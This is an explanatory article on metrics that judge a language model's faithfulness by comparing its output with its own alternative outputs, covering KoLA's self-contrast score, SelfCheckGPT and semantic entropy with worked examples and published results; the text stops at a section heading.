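# Self-contrast metrics: judging faithfulness by comparing a model's output with its own alternative outputs

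## Faithfulness, prior knowledge and the idea of comparing a model with itself

A self-contrast metric automatically scores a language model's text by comparing it with other output from the same model. That output can be a second version written when the model is given more facts, further answers to the same prompt, or the model's reply when asked again. A large difference usually counts against the text. The name comes from *KoLA* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a Tsinghua University benchmark that tests what language models know about the world. Its metric compares the continuation a model writes freely with the one it writes after seeing the true events.

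### Faithfulness and factuality

These metrics are meant to detect what is commonly called hallucination, which is fluent text that is false or that the source doesn't support. The term covers failures of both faithfulness and factuality, though a text can have one of these properties without the other. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with the knowledge source the model worked from, and factuality as accuracy about the real world. From here on, "context" means the text that a model receives and has to follow or continue.

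Suppose a model is given a passage that states, with invented evidence, that wood is magnetic, and is asked for a property of wood. The answer "magnetic" is faithful to the passage but false. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) includes about a thousand multiple-choice items of this kind, based on grade-school science questions and false passages written by a language model.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give an example of the opposite case. A user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be accurate, but a reader cannot confirm it from the source text, which does not contain it.

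Whether such an addition counts as unfaithful depends on the definition. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict one, in which a claim is faithful to a document if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to that document. Claims that the reader cannot verify from the document are unfaithful, as are claims that contradict it, so the date of 1797 is unfaithful. This rule works well for summaries but much less well for open-ended writing, because the continuation of a story has to contain events that the opening does not.

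### Two kinds of prior knowledge

Prior knowledge here means facts that ought to constrain what a model writes. These facts can come from the prompt or from training. In KoLA, human annotators extract the events from the real continuation of a text, and the model receives a list of them before it writes. KoLA calls this foreknowledge. Facts learned in training, which the model can state without being given a source, are called parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

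The two can conflict, as they do in the magnetic-wood questions. Ming and colleagues first asked their science questions with no passage, so a model could use only its parametric knowledge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 96.3% right. They then supplied the false passages, told the model to use only the information in the context, and counted the answer that the passage supported as correct. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 47.5%, although people scored 95% on a subset of the same questions. Most likely, the model's knowledge from training often overrode the passage. The score alone doesn't rule out misreading, but a model that handles the science so well could probably follow the passages. Newer models may do better. The design of the test matters more here than the score, because it shows that the same answer can be right by one kind of prior knowledge and wrong by the other.

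This is a problem for any metric based on agreement. A model that reads the false passage and answers "magnetic" ten times out of ten agrees with itself perfectly, and so does a model that ignores the passage every time. We can learn about faithfulness from such agreement only if we know which source of knowledge the comparison tests.

### Why compare a model with itself

The obvious way to check a text is to compare it with a trustworthy source, but often no suitable source exists. References, which are texts people wrote for the same task, exist for benchmark items and very little else. A database may not cover the subject, and Alansari and Luqman warn that detectors which look facts up are extremely sensitive to the quality of what they search. People can check the text instead, but Yu and colleagues describe manual checking of open-domain knowledge as slow, costly work that does not scale.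 Another option is to use the probabilities a language model computes for each possible next word, since low probabilities can be a sign of doubt, but many commercial services return only the text. However, more text from the same model is nearly always available.

KoLA is a partial exception because it does have human-written references. It uses self-contrast to reduce the influence of style. The similarity score between a model's story and a person's story reflects vocabulary, fluency and sentence length as well as events. Two stories by the same model probably share most of those habits, so differences between them should have more to do with content. This seems right but isn't guaranteed, because a long list of facts in the prompt can change a model's style as well as its content.

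The approach's weakness is that the comparison need not include anything from outside the model. Alansari and Luqman find that methods that rely on a model's consistency with itself handle subtle factual errors poorly and depend heavily on the choice of prompts and on how the answers are sampled.

A designer can vary the information given to the model, the random draw or the question. KoLA varies the information by giving the model the same story opening with and without the list of true events. Varying the draw means running the model again on the same prompt. Models usually pick each next word at random, with probabilities computed from the text so far, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick unlikely words. Each output drawn this way is called a sample. Varying the question means asking for the same fact in other words, or showing the model its earlier answer and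 asking whether it still holds.

The meaning of a difference between outputs depends on how the outputs were produced. If new facts change a story, the model evidently had not predicted those facts, which is not necessarily a fault. If answers to the same prompt vary between samples, the model has no settled answer to it. If an answer changes with the wording of the question, it may depend more on the wording than on the model's knowledge.

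*Self-Contrast* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "self-contrast" for a prompting method rather than a metric. In this method, a model compares several of its own solutions and draws up a checklist for revising them.

### Tools for comparing two texts

Every self-contrast metric needs some way of deciding how far two texts agree. The oldest in common use here is ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. The words need not stand next to each other. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, give the standard definition. Let L be the length of that longest shared sequence, m the number of words in the text under test and n the number in the reference. Then

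precision P = L / m, recall R = L / n, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The general formula has a weight that can favour precision or recall, and F1 is the version that treats them equally. It simplifies to 2L / (m + n), so swapping the two texts leaves it unchanged. That is convenient when both come from one model and neither is really the reference. Some short invented sentences show how it behaves:

| Reference | Text under test | L | Precision | Recall | F1 |
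|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rebels lost the battle at dawn | At dawn the rebels lost | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.50 |
| The rebels were ready for the battle | The rebels were not ready for the battle | 7 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The rebels were ready for the battle | The rebels had prepared to fight | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.31 |

In the top row, the words "at dawn" occur in both sentences but don't add to the score because their position differs. The other two rows are more worrying, because a sentence that says the opposite scores 0.93 and a fair paraphrase scores 0.31. *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2019) describes both failures. It also reports that ROUGE was worse than a neural similarity model at ranking sentences by whether they contradicted another sentence, were neutral towards it or followed from it. Neural metrics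 can also fail on negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) gives an example in which a negated sentence scores 0.67 on BLEURT-20, a well-established learned metric.

Length also affects the ROUGE-L score. L cannot exceed the length of the shorter text, so a five-word reference answer and a hundred-word response can score at most 10/105, or about 0.10, even if the response contains the whole answer. Two outputs of one model will often be closer in length, which is a point in favour of using ROUGE-L for self-contrast.

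A natural language inference (NLI) model compares the meanings of two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines the labels by what follows if the premise is true. An entailed hypothesis must then be true, a contradictory one must be false, and a neutral one could be either. In its example, the premise "She didn't promise to help him" entails "She didn't promise him help", contradicts "She promised to help him", and is neutral towards "She promised not to help him". Word overlap would be of little use in telling these relations apart. Models learn the task from large sets of labelled pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) released an early set of 570,000 pairs written by people.

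Entailment tests of faithfulness treat the context as the premise and the output as the hypothesis. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, notes that most work keeps only the entailment score. An output that contradicts the source and one that merely adds something both get a low score, so the 1797 date and a wrong author for the novel can get similar scores.

Entailment is also directional. In a textbook example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), if two women are hugging, they are showing affection, but they could show affection without hugging. When comparing two outputs of one model, the evaluator has to choose which is the premise or run the test both ways. Symmetric similarity scores don't capture this difference. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with training meant to produce similar lists for texts that state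 the same facts. On the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, its average similarity was 0.89 for entailing pairs and still 0.80 for contradictory ones.

The third tool is another language model, or the same one, acting as judge. It receives the question, the answer and usually a reference or source document, and returns a verdict. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this method and ROUGE-L with human judgment. Three annotators labelled 200 short answers from a Mistral model, selected so that ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge often disagreed. Agreement with the human labels was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L, counting a ROUGE-L score below 0.3 as an error. The published figures fit a sample with 70 wrong answers, where each method caught 67 of them, the judge also flagged 24 correct answers, and ROUGE-L flagged 100. Selecting for disagreement exaggerates the gap, because at least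 one method must do badly on such a sample, but the result does show that people tend to agree with the judge when the two methods differ.

Judges make many mistakes. Si and colleagues tested a range of models on 12 sets of claims and source documents, and GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100, compared with 84.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode. Self-contrast has a further problem of its own when the judge is the model that wrote the text, because it judges using the same parametric knowledge, including any errors.

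### How researchers report agreement with people

A metric is useful only if its scores track human judgement, and three statistics are commonly used to check this. Spearman's rank correlation coefficient suits human ratings on a scale. It compares two rankings of the same items and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If people rank four texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, D is 2 and the coefficient is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The coefficient depends only on order, so a metric could rank ten bad texts perfectly while giving them all high scores.

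When the human labels are "good" and "bad", the usual statistic is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad outputs a detector catches against the share of good outputs it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad output as worse than a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5. ROUGE-L looks better by this measure than it did on the 200 hand-picked answers. *The Illusion of Progress* reports an AUROC of 0.88 for ROUGE-L and 0.78 for an NLI-based metric on a Llama model's answers across three question-answering datasets, with the judge's verdicts as labels.

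The area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC, is computed from recall, which is again the share of bad outputs caught, and precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are bad. Precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are bad, it flags 400 of them and 50 good ones, for a precision of 0.89. If only 50 are bad, it flags 40 of them and 95 good ones, and precision drops to 0.30, although the detector's AUROC stays the same. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of bad outputs, so a score of 0.6 can be poor on a dataset with many errors and excellent on one with few.

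Skewed data can inflate a detector's apparent performance in other ways. Kulkarni and colleagues found two metrics whose correct predictions overlapped by more than 80% on two sets of dialogues. Both metrics had labelled every output a hallucination, and most outputs in those sets were hallucinations.

The source of the labels also matters. Many studies of hallucination detectors have used ROUGE-L against a reference to decide which answers were wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* tested perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model's words are under its own predictions, on the Mistral model's answers to real search queries. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with labels from ROUGE-L, but 0.584 with the judge's labels for the same answers.

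## The KoLA metric: one continuation written with the facts and one without

KoLA sorts its 19 tasks into four levels, which Yu and colleagues adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from learning theory. The lower levels cover recalling facts, extracting them from texts and reasoning with them. The top level, "knowledge creating", covers producing new and reasonable knowledge from known facts. A program can mark a question about somebody's occupation by comparing the reply with the stored answer, but an invented event is much harder to mark because one that appears in no source may be a sensible guess or a hallucination.

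To do this without human raters, Yu and colleagues limited the task to narrative texts (history, news and fiction). Creating knowledge in a narrative mostly means thinking of plausible next events, and annotators can list the events in a real text.

### The texts and their events

Knowledge creating has two tasks, with 95 test items each. One uses Wikipedia articles, which Yu and colleagues assume every model has seen in training. The other uses news articles and online fiction, mostly from a fan-fiction site. The first set of news and fiction dates from January to April 2023, so the models of the time had probably not seen it.

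Each item splits a human-written text into its opening, called the context (C), and the rest, called the reference (R). Annotators list the events in R, and this list is called the foreknowledge (K). Each entry contains a trigger (the word that expresses the event), an event type, and the people and things involved. One Wikipedia item concerns Freddie Gray, who died in 2015 after Baltimore police arrested him. The context ends with the suspension of six officers, and in the reference the state's attorney, Marilyn Mosby, charges them. The entry for this event has the trigger "charges", Mosby as the agent, the six officers as the people affected, and the medical examiner's finding of homicide as the reason.

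The annotators worked with 159 event types, each with about seven roles. For Wikipedia, they started from MAVEN, a dataset that already marks triggers and types. For the recent texts, software proposed the events, and the annotators corrected or deleted them and filled in the roles. The software found only 72.6% of the events in a test on MAVEN. The annotators' listed duties don't include adding events the software missed, so some events in the recent texts are probably missing from K.

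### From two completions to a score

The model first receives C with an instruction to complete the text, and writes the free completion, T. It then receives C and K with an instruction to include all the listed events, and writes the informed completion, T_k. The prompts also contain up to five worked examples, depending on how long an input the model can take.

Both completions can be up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The temperature is zero, so the model always picks the most probable next token. With almost no randomness, any difference between T and T_k should come from the change in the prompt.

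The self-contrast metric is the ROUGE-L F1 score between the two completions, written here as sim(T, T_k). T_k should retell the real events in the model's own style, so if T closely resembles it, the model has produced similar events without being told about them. Yu and colleagues compare this ability to foresight. A low score means the facts changed the story greatly.

There is another way to get a high score, which the designers foresaw. A model may disregard K. It then writes much the same continuation both times, and the two texts agree although the model has foreseen nothing. To guard against this, KoLA averages three similarities:

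score = [sim(T, R) + sim(T, T_k) + sim(T_k, R)] / 3.

The term sim(T, R) compares the model's unaided continuation with the human author's. This is the conventional way to score a continuation, and it is sensitive to style. The self-contrast term, sim(T, T_k), compares the unaided continuation with the one the model writes when given the events, which should share its style. The last term, sim(T_k, R), should be high if the model includes those events and low if it leaves them out.

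A small invented example shows how the terms interact. The context is "After a month of siege, the town had no bread left", and the reference is "The governor opened the gates and surrendered the town". K lists the opening of the gates and the surrender. Three imaginary models complete the text:

| Model | Free completion T | Informed completion T_k | sim(T, R) | sim(T, T_k) | sim(T_k, R) | Average |
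|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipates the events | The governor opened the gates to the enemy | The governor opened the gates and gave up the town | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Uses the events once told | The governor sent a messenger to ask for help | The governor opened the gates and gave up the town | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Ignores the events | The governor sent a messenger to ask for help | The governor sent a messenger to ask for help | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

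In the middle row, T has nine words and T_k has ten. They share only "the governor", so their similarity is 2 × 2 / 19, or 0.21. The model that predicts the surrender gets the best average, as it should. But the model that ignores K scores higher than the model that uses it, even though both made the same guess without K and only the latter followed the instruction.

### Does averaging solve the problem?

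Whatever the wording, the formula gives the same score to a model that ignores the facts completely and one that uses them perfectly. Let r be sim(T, R). If a model ignores K, T_k is identical to T, so the three terms are r, 1 and r, and their average is (1 + 2r) / 3. If a model uses K so well that T_k matches the reference word for word, the terms are r, r and 1, and the average is again (1 + 2r) / 3.

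In practice, the model that ignores K has the advantage. If the list of events has no effect on the output, writing the same text twice is easy at temperature zero, but nobody could reconstruct another author's exact sentences from such a list. Using K improves a model's score only if the gain in similarity to the reference exceeds the loss in similarity between the model's own two texts.

Yu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.61 between sim(T, T_k) and human ratings of faithfulness, but their scores for individual models on the Wikipedia task show the problem. The table below gives six of the 21 models from the first round of testing, with similarities multiplied by 100. The "Gain" column is sim(T_k, R) minus sim(T, R), or how much closer the model came to the real text once it had the facts. The gains and averages are calculated here from the published similarities.

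| Model | sim(T, R) | sim(T_k, R) | Gain | sim(T, T_k) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21.3 | 45.6 | 24.3 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Cohere-command | 19.3 | 27.6 | 8.3 | 47.5 | 31.5 |
| InstructGPT davinci v2 | 22.4 | 43.7 | 21.3 | 26.0 | 30.7 |
| GPT-3 curie | 22.1 | 26.5 | 4.4 | 42.0 | 30.2 |
| BLOOM (7B) | 19.5 | 25.4 | 5.9 | 44.6 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4 | 14.8 | 37.9 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 23.9 |

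Cohere-command, a commercial model, has the highest self-contrast score of all 21, followed by BLOOM, a small open model. GPT-4, which led KoLA's overall ranking, is 19th. The free completions of Cohere-command and BLOOM are no closer to the reference than those of GPT-3.5-turbo, and their informed completions are not much closer either. If their high scores reflected foresight, their free completions should be unusually close. Most likely, K had little effect on what these two models wrote. Each model's free and informed completions may also both repeat phrases from the context, which would raise the overlap further. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

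Averaging moves GPT-4 up from 19th place to 14th, still well below Cohere-command in second, GPT-3 curie in fourth and BLOOM in fifth. These places are based on the published formula, and KoLA's own leaderboard has a different order. Of the three terms, sim(T, T_k) varies most between models, with a range of 33 points against 30 for sim(T_k, R) and 15 for sim(T, R), so the term that needs correcting strongly affects the result. If GPT-4 had repeated its free completion when given the facts, its average would have been (14.8 + 100 + 14.8) / 3, or 43.2, the best score in the table by a wide margin.

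The average works better on the recent news and fiction. There, GPT-4 ranks 14th by self-contrast but third by the average, behind InstructGPT davinci v2 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The models with the highest self-contrast scores are BLOOM, GPT-J, GPT-JT and GPT-NeoX, all between 42 and 45, yet none of them came more than about three points closer to the reference when given the facts. Of the four, only GPT-JT was trained to follow instructions. The others learned mainly to continue text, so it isn't surprising that telling them to include a list of events had little effect. The average puts all four below GPT-4, though BLOOM's 26.7 is close to GPT-4's 27.9.

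So the extra terms reduce the problem but don't remove it. Reporting the gain next to the self-contrast score would be more informative. High self-contrast with almost no gain suggests that the model did not use the facts, unless its free completion was already very close to the reference. Low self-contrast with a large gain suggests that the model did not predict the events but could use them when given the facts. An average mixes these quite different abilities.

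A low self-contrast score can also have a cause unrelated to foresight. KoLA gives a zero to any item whose prompt is too long for the model even with a single worked example, and the list of events makes the informed prompt much longer. Three models, FLAN-T5, UL2 and T0++, could take only 512 tokens, and they are the only ones whose sim(T_k, R) on the recent texts is close to 1 out of 100. T0++ scored 15.8 for its free completions against the reference, close to GPT-4's 17.5, but only 4.5 for self-contrast. Its informed completions were probably missing in most cases. Vicuna, an open chat model, showed a similar collapse in the second round, with a self-contrast score of 3.7 although its free completions were among the closest to the reference. The reason is less clear for Vicuna, because it accepts 2,048 tokens, as do several models whose scores did not collapse.

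### Word overlap in place of events

KoLA's annotators carefully list the events, but the list is used in the prompt and not in the scoring, where ROUGE-L compares strings of words. In the siege example, a model might write "The town fell after its commander let the besiegers in". This forecast is correct, but it scores only 4/19, or 0.21, against the reference. The sentence about the messenger scores slightly higher, at 0.22, even though no one surrenders in it.

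The published scores suggest that this matters in practice. The 21 models' free completions average 17.9 against the reference on Wikipedia and 16.2 on the recent texts. The models had probably read the Wikipedia articles and could not have read most of the recent texts, so the difference might be much larger if the score reflected knowledge of events. The comparison is loose because the texts differ in subject and length. Still, GPT-4 ranks first in KoLA's tests of recalling facts, yet its free completions of Wikipedia articles are less like the originals than those of 17 other models. Style or length seems to explain this better than ignorance does. Part of each score also comes from common words such as "the" and "of", which any two English texts will share, so it would help to know what two unrelated continuations score.

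Self-contrast does not fully remove the influence of writing style, although Yu and colleagues write that it does. The entries in K often contain phrases taken directly from the reference. In the item about Freddie Gray, for example, the list repeats the prosecutors' statement from the article word for word. A model that copies these phrases into T_k partly adopts the human author's style, so its two completions differ in style as well as in content. Copying also raises sim(T_k, R), so a large gain shows that the model used the list but not that it built a sensible story from it. Two of the three terms in the combined score also compare the model's text with the human one, which brings back the effect of style that self-contrast was supposed to reduce.

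The length limit may matter too. The annotators marked an average of 57.8 events per article. If even half of these fall in the continuation, the model has to fit about 29 events into 256 tokens, or perhaps 200 words, which leaves about seven words for each. A model that tells the first few events well would leave out most of K, and one that squeezes everything in would write something closer to a list than a narrative, which is unlikely to resemble its free completion.

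### One future counts as right

The metric also judges every model against the events in the human-written continuation. If a besieged town has no bread, sending for help is a reasonable next event, but it gets a low score because the human author wrote about a surrender instead. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underestimate a model whose ideas are new and reasonable but differ from the human text. This is awkward for a test of knowledge creation, since novelty is part of what the task was supposed to measure.

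How serious the problem is depends on the kind of text. History has one true sequence of events, and a continuation that departs from it is false, however plausible. But a model can then succeed by recalling the article rather than creating a continuation. Recent news also has one true sequence, but the opening may give no basis for predicting it. One of KoLA's items begins with an investigation into a dispute between two American soccer families. The real continuation includes the facts that an official had left his job the month before and that an assistant was serving as interim coach. A careful writer who did not know these facts would do better to omit them than to guess. Fiction has no true sequence, only the one the author preferred.

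A low sim(T, T_k) is therefore weak evidence of hallucination. If the model used K and the low score isn't just due to different wording for the same events, the score shows that the model's guess differed from the annotated events. The guess can still be consistent with the context. In the siege example, the free completion about the messenger contradicts nothing in the opening sentence.

### The human work that remains

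KoLA needs people to annotate each text, but not to rate each model's output. This saves work because the same annotations serve for any number of models. Yu and colleagues put the cost of event annotation at about $400 for each round of testing, which is modest for a benchmark. Annotation is still difficult. Quality checkers passed 67% of the annotations at the first attempt in one round of checks and 91% in another, and sent the rest back. Agreement between annotators was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

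The metric works only on annotated texts. A user who asks a model to continue their own text has no reference or list of later events to put in the informed prompt. The metric can therefore compare models on prepared items, but it cannot check an individual new output, which is what most users of a hallucination detector want.

### Later use

Few other researchers appear to have adopted the metric. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) lists KoLA among its knowledge benchmarks but gives the metric only as "Custom Scores". One reason may be that suitable data is hard to get. Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, THU-KEG (2023), released evaluation scripts and the raw results of 21 models, but its public download contains only five examples for each task. Anyone applying the metric to new texts has to annotate the events first.

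Unlike KoLA, *Beyond Factuality* (2023) judges generated knowledge by searching an expert knowledge base or the internet for evidence on each sentence a model writes, so it doesn't need annotated references. It also scores relevance and coherence separately from factuality, so that fluent writing can't offset false statements in a single score. This approach suits statements about established facts, but it would not help much with the next chapter of a story, for which no evidence exists.

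*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) deals more directly with the problem of the single right future. It tries to separate valuable invention from defective hallucination by rating outputs for originality, value and feasibility on five-point scales. An output counts as valuable invention if it scores at least 4 for originality and for value and at least 3 for feasibility, even if it departs in part from the facts, so a good idea that no human author had written down could still do well. The drawback is that the method again involves human reviewers, who check the results of the automatic evaluation to make them more reliable.

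## SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy: comparing an answer with further samples

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, both from 2023, can check an answer someone has just received from a chatbot, which KoLA's metric cannot do. They run the same prompt several times and measure how much the outputs agree.

### Why a known fact should recur

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. A model has probably seen Lionel Messi's name many times in training, so after "Lionel Messi is a" it gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. "John Smith" doesn't identify a particular person, so after "John Smith is a" many professions get similar probabilities. The model still has to write something, so its choice is close to random. Ten samples would probably all call Messi a footballer, but they might give John Smith six different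 jobs.

This reasoning can fail in two ways. A model may repeat the same error in every sample, a problem that a later section examines. A true detail may also be missing from most samples because the model wrote about something else. For example, one sampled biography of a politician might mention her military service while four others omit it, even if the model would answer correctly when asked about it. Such omissions are common in long passages, which SelfCheckGPT was built for. They matter less for short answers to direct questions, which semantic entropy was first used for, because every sample has to address the same point.

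### How SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence

The model first writes a main response at temperature 0. It then answers the same prompt N more times at temperature 1, with N = 20 in the original test. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the main response with each of the N samples and averages the results. A score near 0 means the samples agree with the sentence, and a score near 1 means they don't.

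There are five versions, which differ in how they make the comparison. The most accurate one prompts a language model. The judge receives one sample as context and one sentence from the main response, and says whether the context supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. If x_n is the result for sample n, the sentence's score is

S_prompt = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N) / N.

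This is essentially the share of samples that fail to support the sentence. A sample that omits the sentence's claim doesn't support it, so the judge should answer "No", just as it should for a contradiction. True but optional details can therefore get bad scores.

The NLI version treats the sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. Let z_e and z_c be the NLI model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction. Then

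p_n = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)) and S_NLI = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N.

The formula leaves out the neutral label, so it can make an omission look like a contradiction. Suppose the NLI model assigns a pair probabilities of 95% for neutral, 4% for contradiction and 1% for entailment. Then p_n is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8, which suggests a fairly clear contradiction even though the model gave that label only 4%. If the two small numbers are swapped, p_n drops to 0.2. So when a sample doesn't mention a detail, its contribution to the score depends on how a small remaining probability is split between contradiction and entailment, and that split may be arbitrary.

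The other three versions don't ask directly whether a sample supports a sentence:

- The BERTScore version uses a learned measure of similarity between sentences. It finds the closest sentence in each sample, averages these similarities and subtracts the average from 1.
- The question-answering version writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A separate model answers them once from the main response and once from each sample, and the score rises with the number of mismatches.
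- The n-gram version counts how often words or short word sequences occur in the samples and the main response together. In its most useful form it looks only at single words, and a sentence's score depends on its rarest word.

Counting words takes little compute but treats synonyms as unrelated. *SelfCheck-Eval* uses a database of word representations to find words with nearly identical meanings and adds up their probabilities, so "doctor" in one sample could count in favour of "physician" in another.

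### The test on GPT-3 biographies

Manakul, Liusie and Gales made their own dataset because they had no suitable one. They picked 238 subjects, nearly all of them people, from among the longest articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-003, then the state of the art, wrote a Wikipedia-style passage on each. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. They found that 516 (27.0%) were accurate, 631 (33.1%) had minor inaccuracies and 761 (39.9%) had major ones, meaning the whole sentence was invented.

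Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences. Their Cohen's kappa, which is on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.595 with all three labels and 0.748 when minor and major inaccuracies were combined. The annotators evidently found it easier to tell whether a sentence contained an error than to judge how serious it was. When they disagreed, the dataset uses the worse label, which slightly raises the share of sentences labelled inaccurate.

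The table gives the main results, multiplied by 100 as in the original. The first three columns of figures are areas under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). In the harder "Invented sentences" task, the detector has to find sentences with major inaccuracies after the removal of 32 passages that GPT-3 had made up completely. The last column compares average passage scores with the human labels using Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line.

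| Method | False sentences | Invented sentences | True sentences | Passages (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
| GPT-3's average word probability | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| SelfCheckGPT, single words | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
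| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.32 |
| Prompt, with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 93.59 | 65.26 | 73.11 | 85.90 |

The prompt version did best, and the NLI version came close with much less computation. Both beat GPT-3's own word probabilities. Substituting another model's probabilities worked badly. The average word probability from LLaMA, an open model, gave a PR-AUC of 75.43 for detecting false sentences, barely above chance.

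The figures for the prompt version come from ChatGPT judging GPT-3's text against GPT-3's own samples. In a smaller run with four samples, GPT-3 judged its own text and reached a Pearson correlation of 73.11, compared with 76.47 for ChatGPT. The two judges agreed on about 82% of 7,632 comparisons. A model can apparently judge its own output this way, though a more capable model is somewhat more accurate.

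For the bottom row, Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article and asked the same question about each sentence. The correlation with human scores rose from 78.32 to 85.90. Twenty samples from the model are therefore a fairly good substitute for a trustworthy source on this task, but a single true paragraph is better. Its advantage might be larger if it covered the person's whole life, since it cannot support true statements about matters it omits.

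### What the high share of errors does to the figures

The prompt version has a PR-AUC of 93.42 out of 100 for detecting false sentences, but flagging sentences at random would score about 73, because 1,392 of the 1,908 sentences contain an error. The prompt version closes about 76% of the gap between random flagging and a perfect score for false sentences, 55% for true sentences and only 33% for invented ones. This rescaling is rough, because PR-AUC does not rise evenly with a detector's quality, but it gives a better idea of the remaining difficulty than the raw score does.

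The high share of errors also hides differences between methods. Replacing the samples with a Wikipedia paragraph improves the detection of false sentences by only 0.17 points, from 93.42 to 93.59, but it improves the detection of invented sentences, which are less common, by 12 points.

A second dataset, FavaMultiSamples, tests the method on text in which most sentences are true. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) built it for *FactSelfCheck* from 460 responses by GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 to requests for information, which other researchers had already had annotated by hand, and generated 20 samples for each. Only 21.7% of the 5,660 sentences contain an error. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.60 on the GPT-3 biographies and 46.91 on FavaMultiSamples. The NLI version fell from 92.50 to 32.58.

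Much of that drop would occur even if the detector worked equally well on both sets. If it caught 80% of false sentences and wrongly flagged 20% of true ones, 92% of its flags would be correct on the GPT-3 biographies but only 53% on FavaMultiSamples. The NLI version probably did get worse, though, since its score is 14% of the way from chance to perfect on FavaMultiSamples, compared with 72% on the biographies. The passages in FavaMultiSamples are longer, cover many subjects and often contain lists, so samples may well leave out more of each other's details, which the NLI formula handles poorly.

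The second set of figures is probably more relevant to anyone who wants to use SelfCheckGPT on a current model, because users are unlikely to rely on a system that gets three in four sentences wrong.

### Semantic entropy: grouping samples by meaning

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that the entropy of a model's exact wording can be misleading. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Counted as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). But the first two mean the same thing, and merging them into one outcome with probability 0.9 lowers the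 entropy to 0.33 nats.

The method therefore groups the samples by meaning before it computes the entropy. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. The comparison has to include the question, since "Paris" on its own isn't a statement and entails nothing. An NLI model or a general language model checks entailment in each direction.

A procedure then builds the clusters by taking the answers one at a time and comparing each with the first member of every existing cluster. An answer joins a cluster if it and that first member entail each other, and starts a new cluster if it matches none. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but if they all mean the same thing, nine comparisons are enough.

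Let P(c) be the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning c. The semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where the sum runs over all the clusters. In the standard version, P(c) comes from adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in the cluster and rescaling so that all clusters sum to 1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also give a discrete version for services that return only text. There, P(c) is simply the share of samples in the cluster. The two versions performed about equally well.

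### One example, two scores

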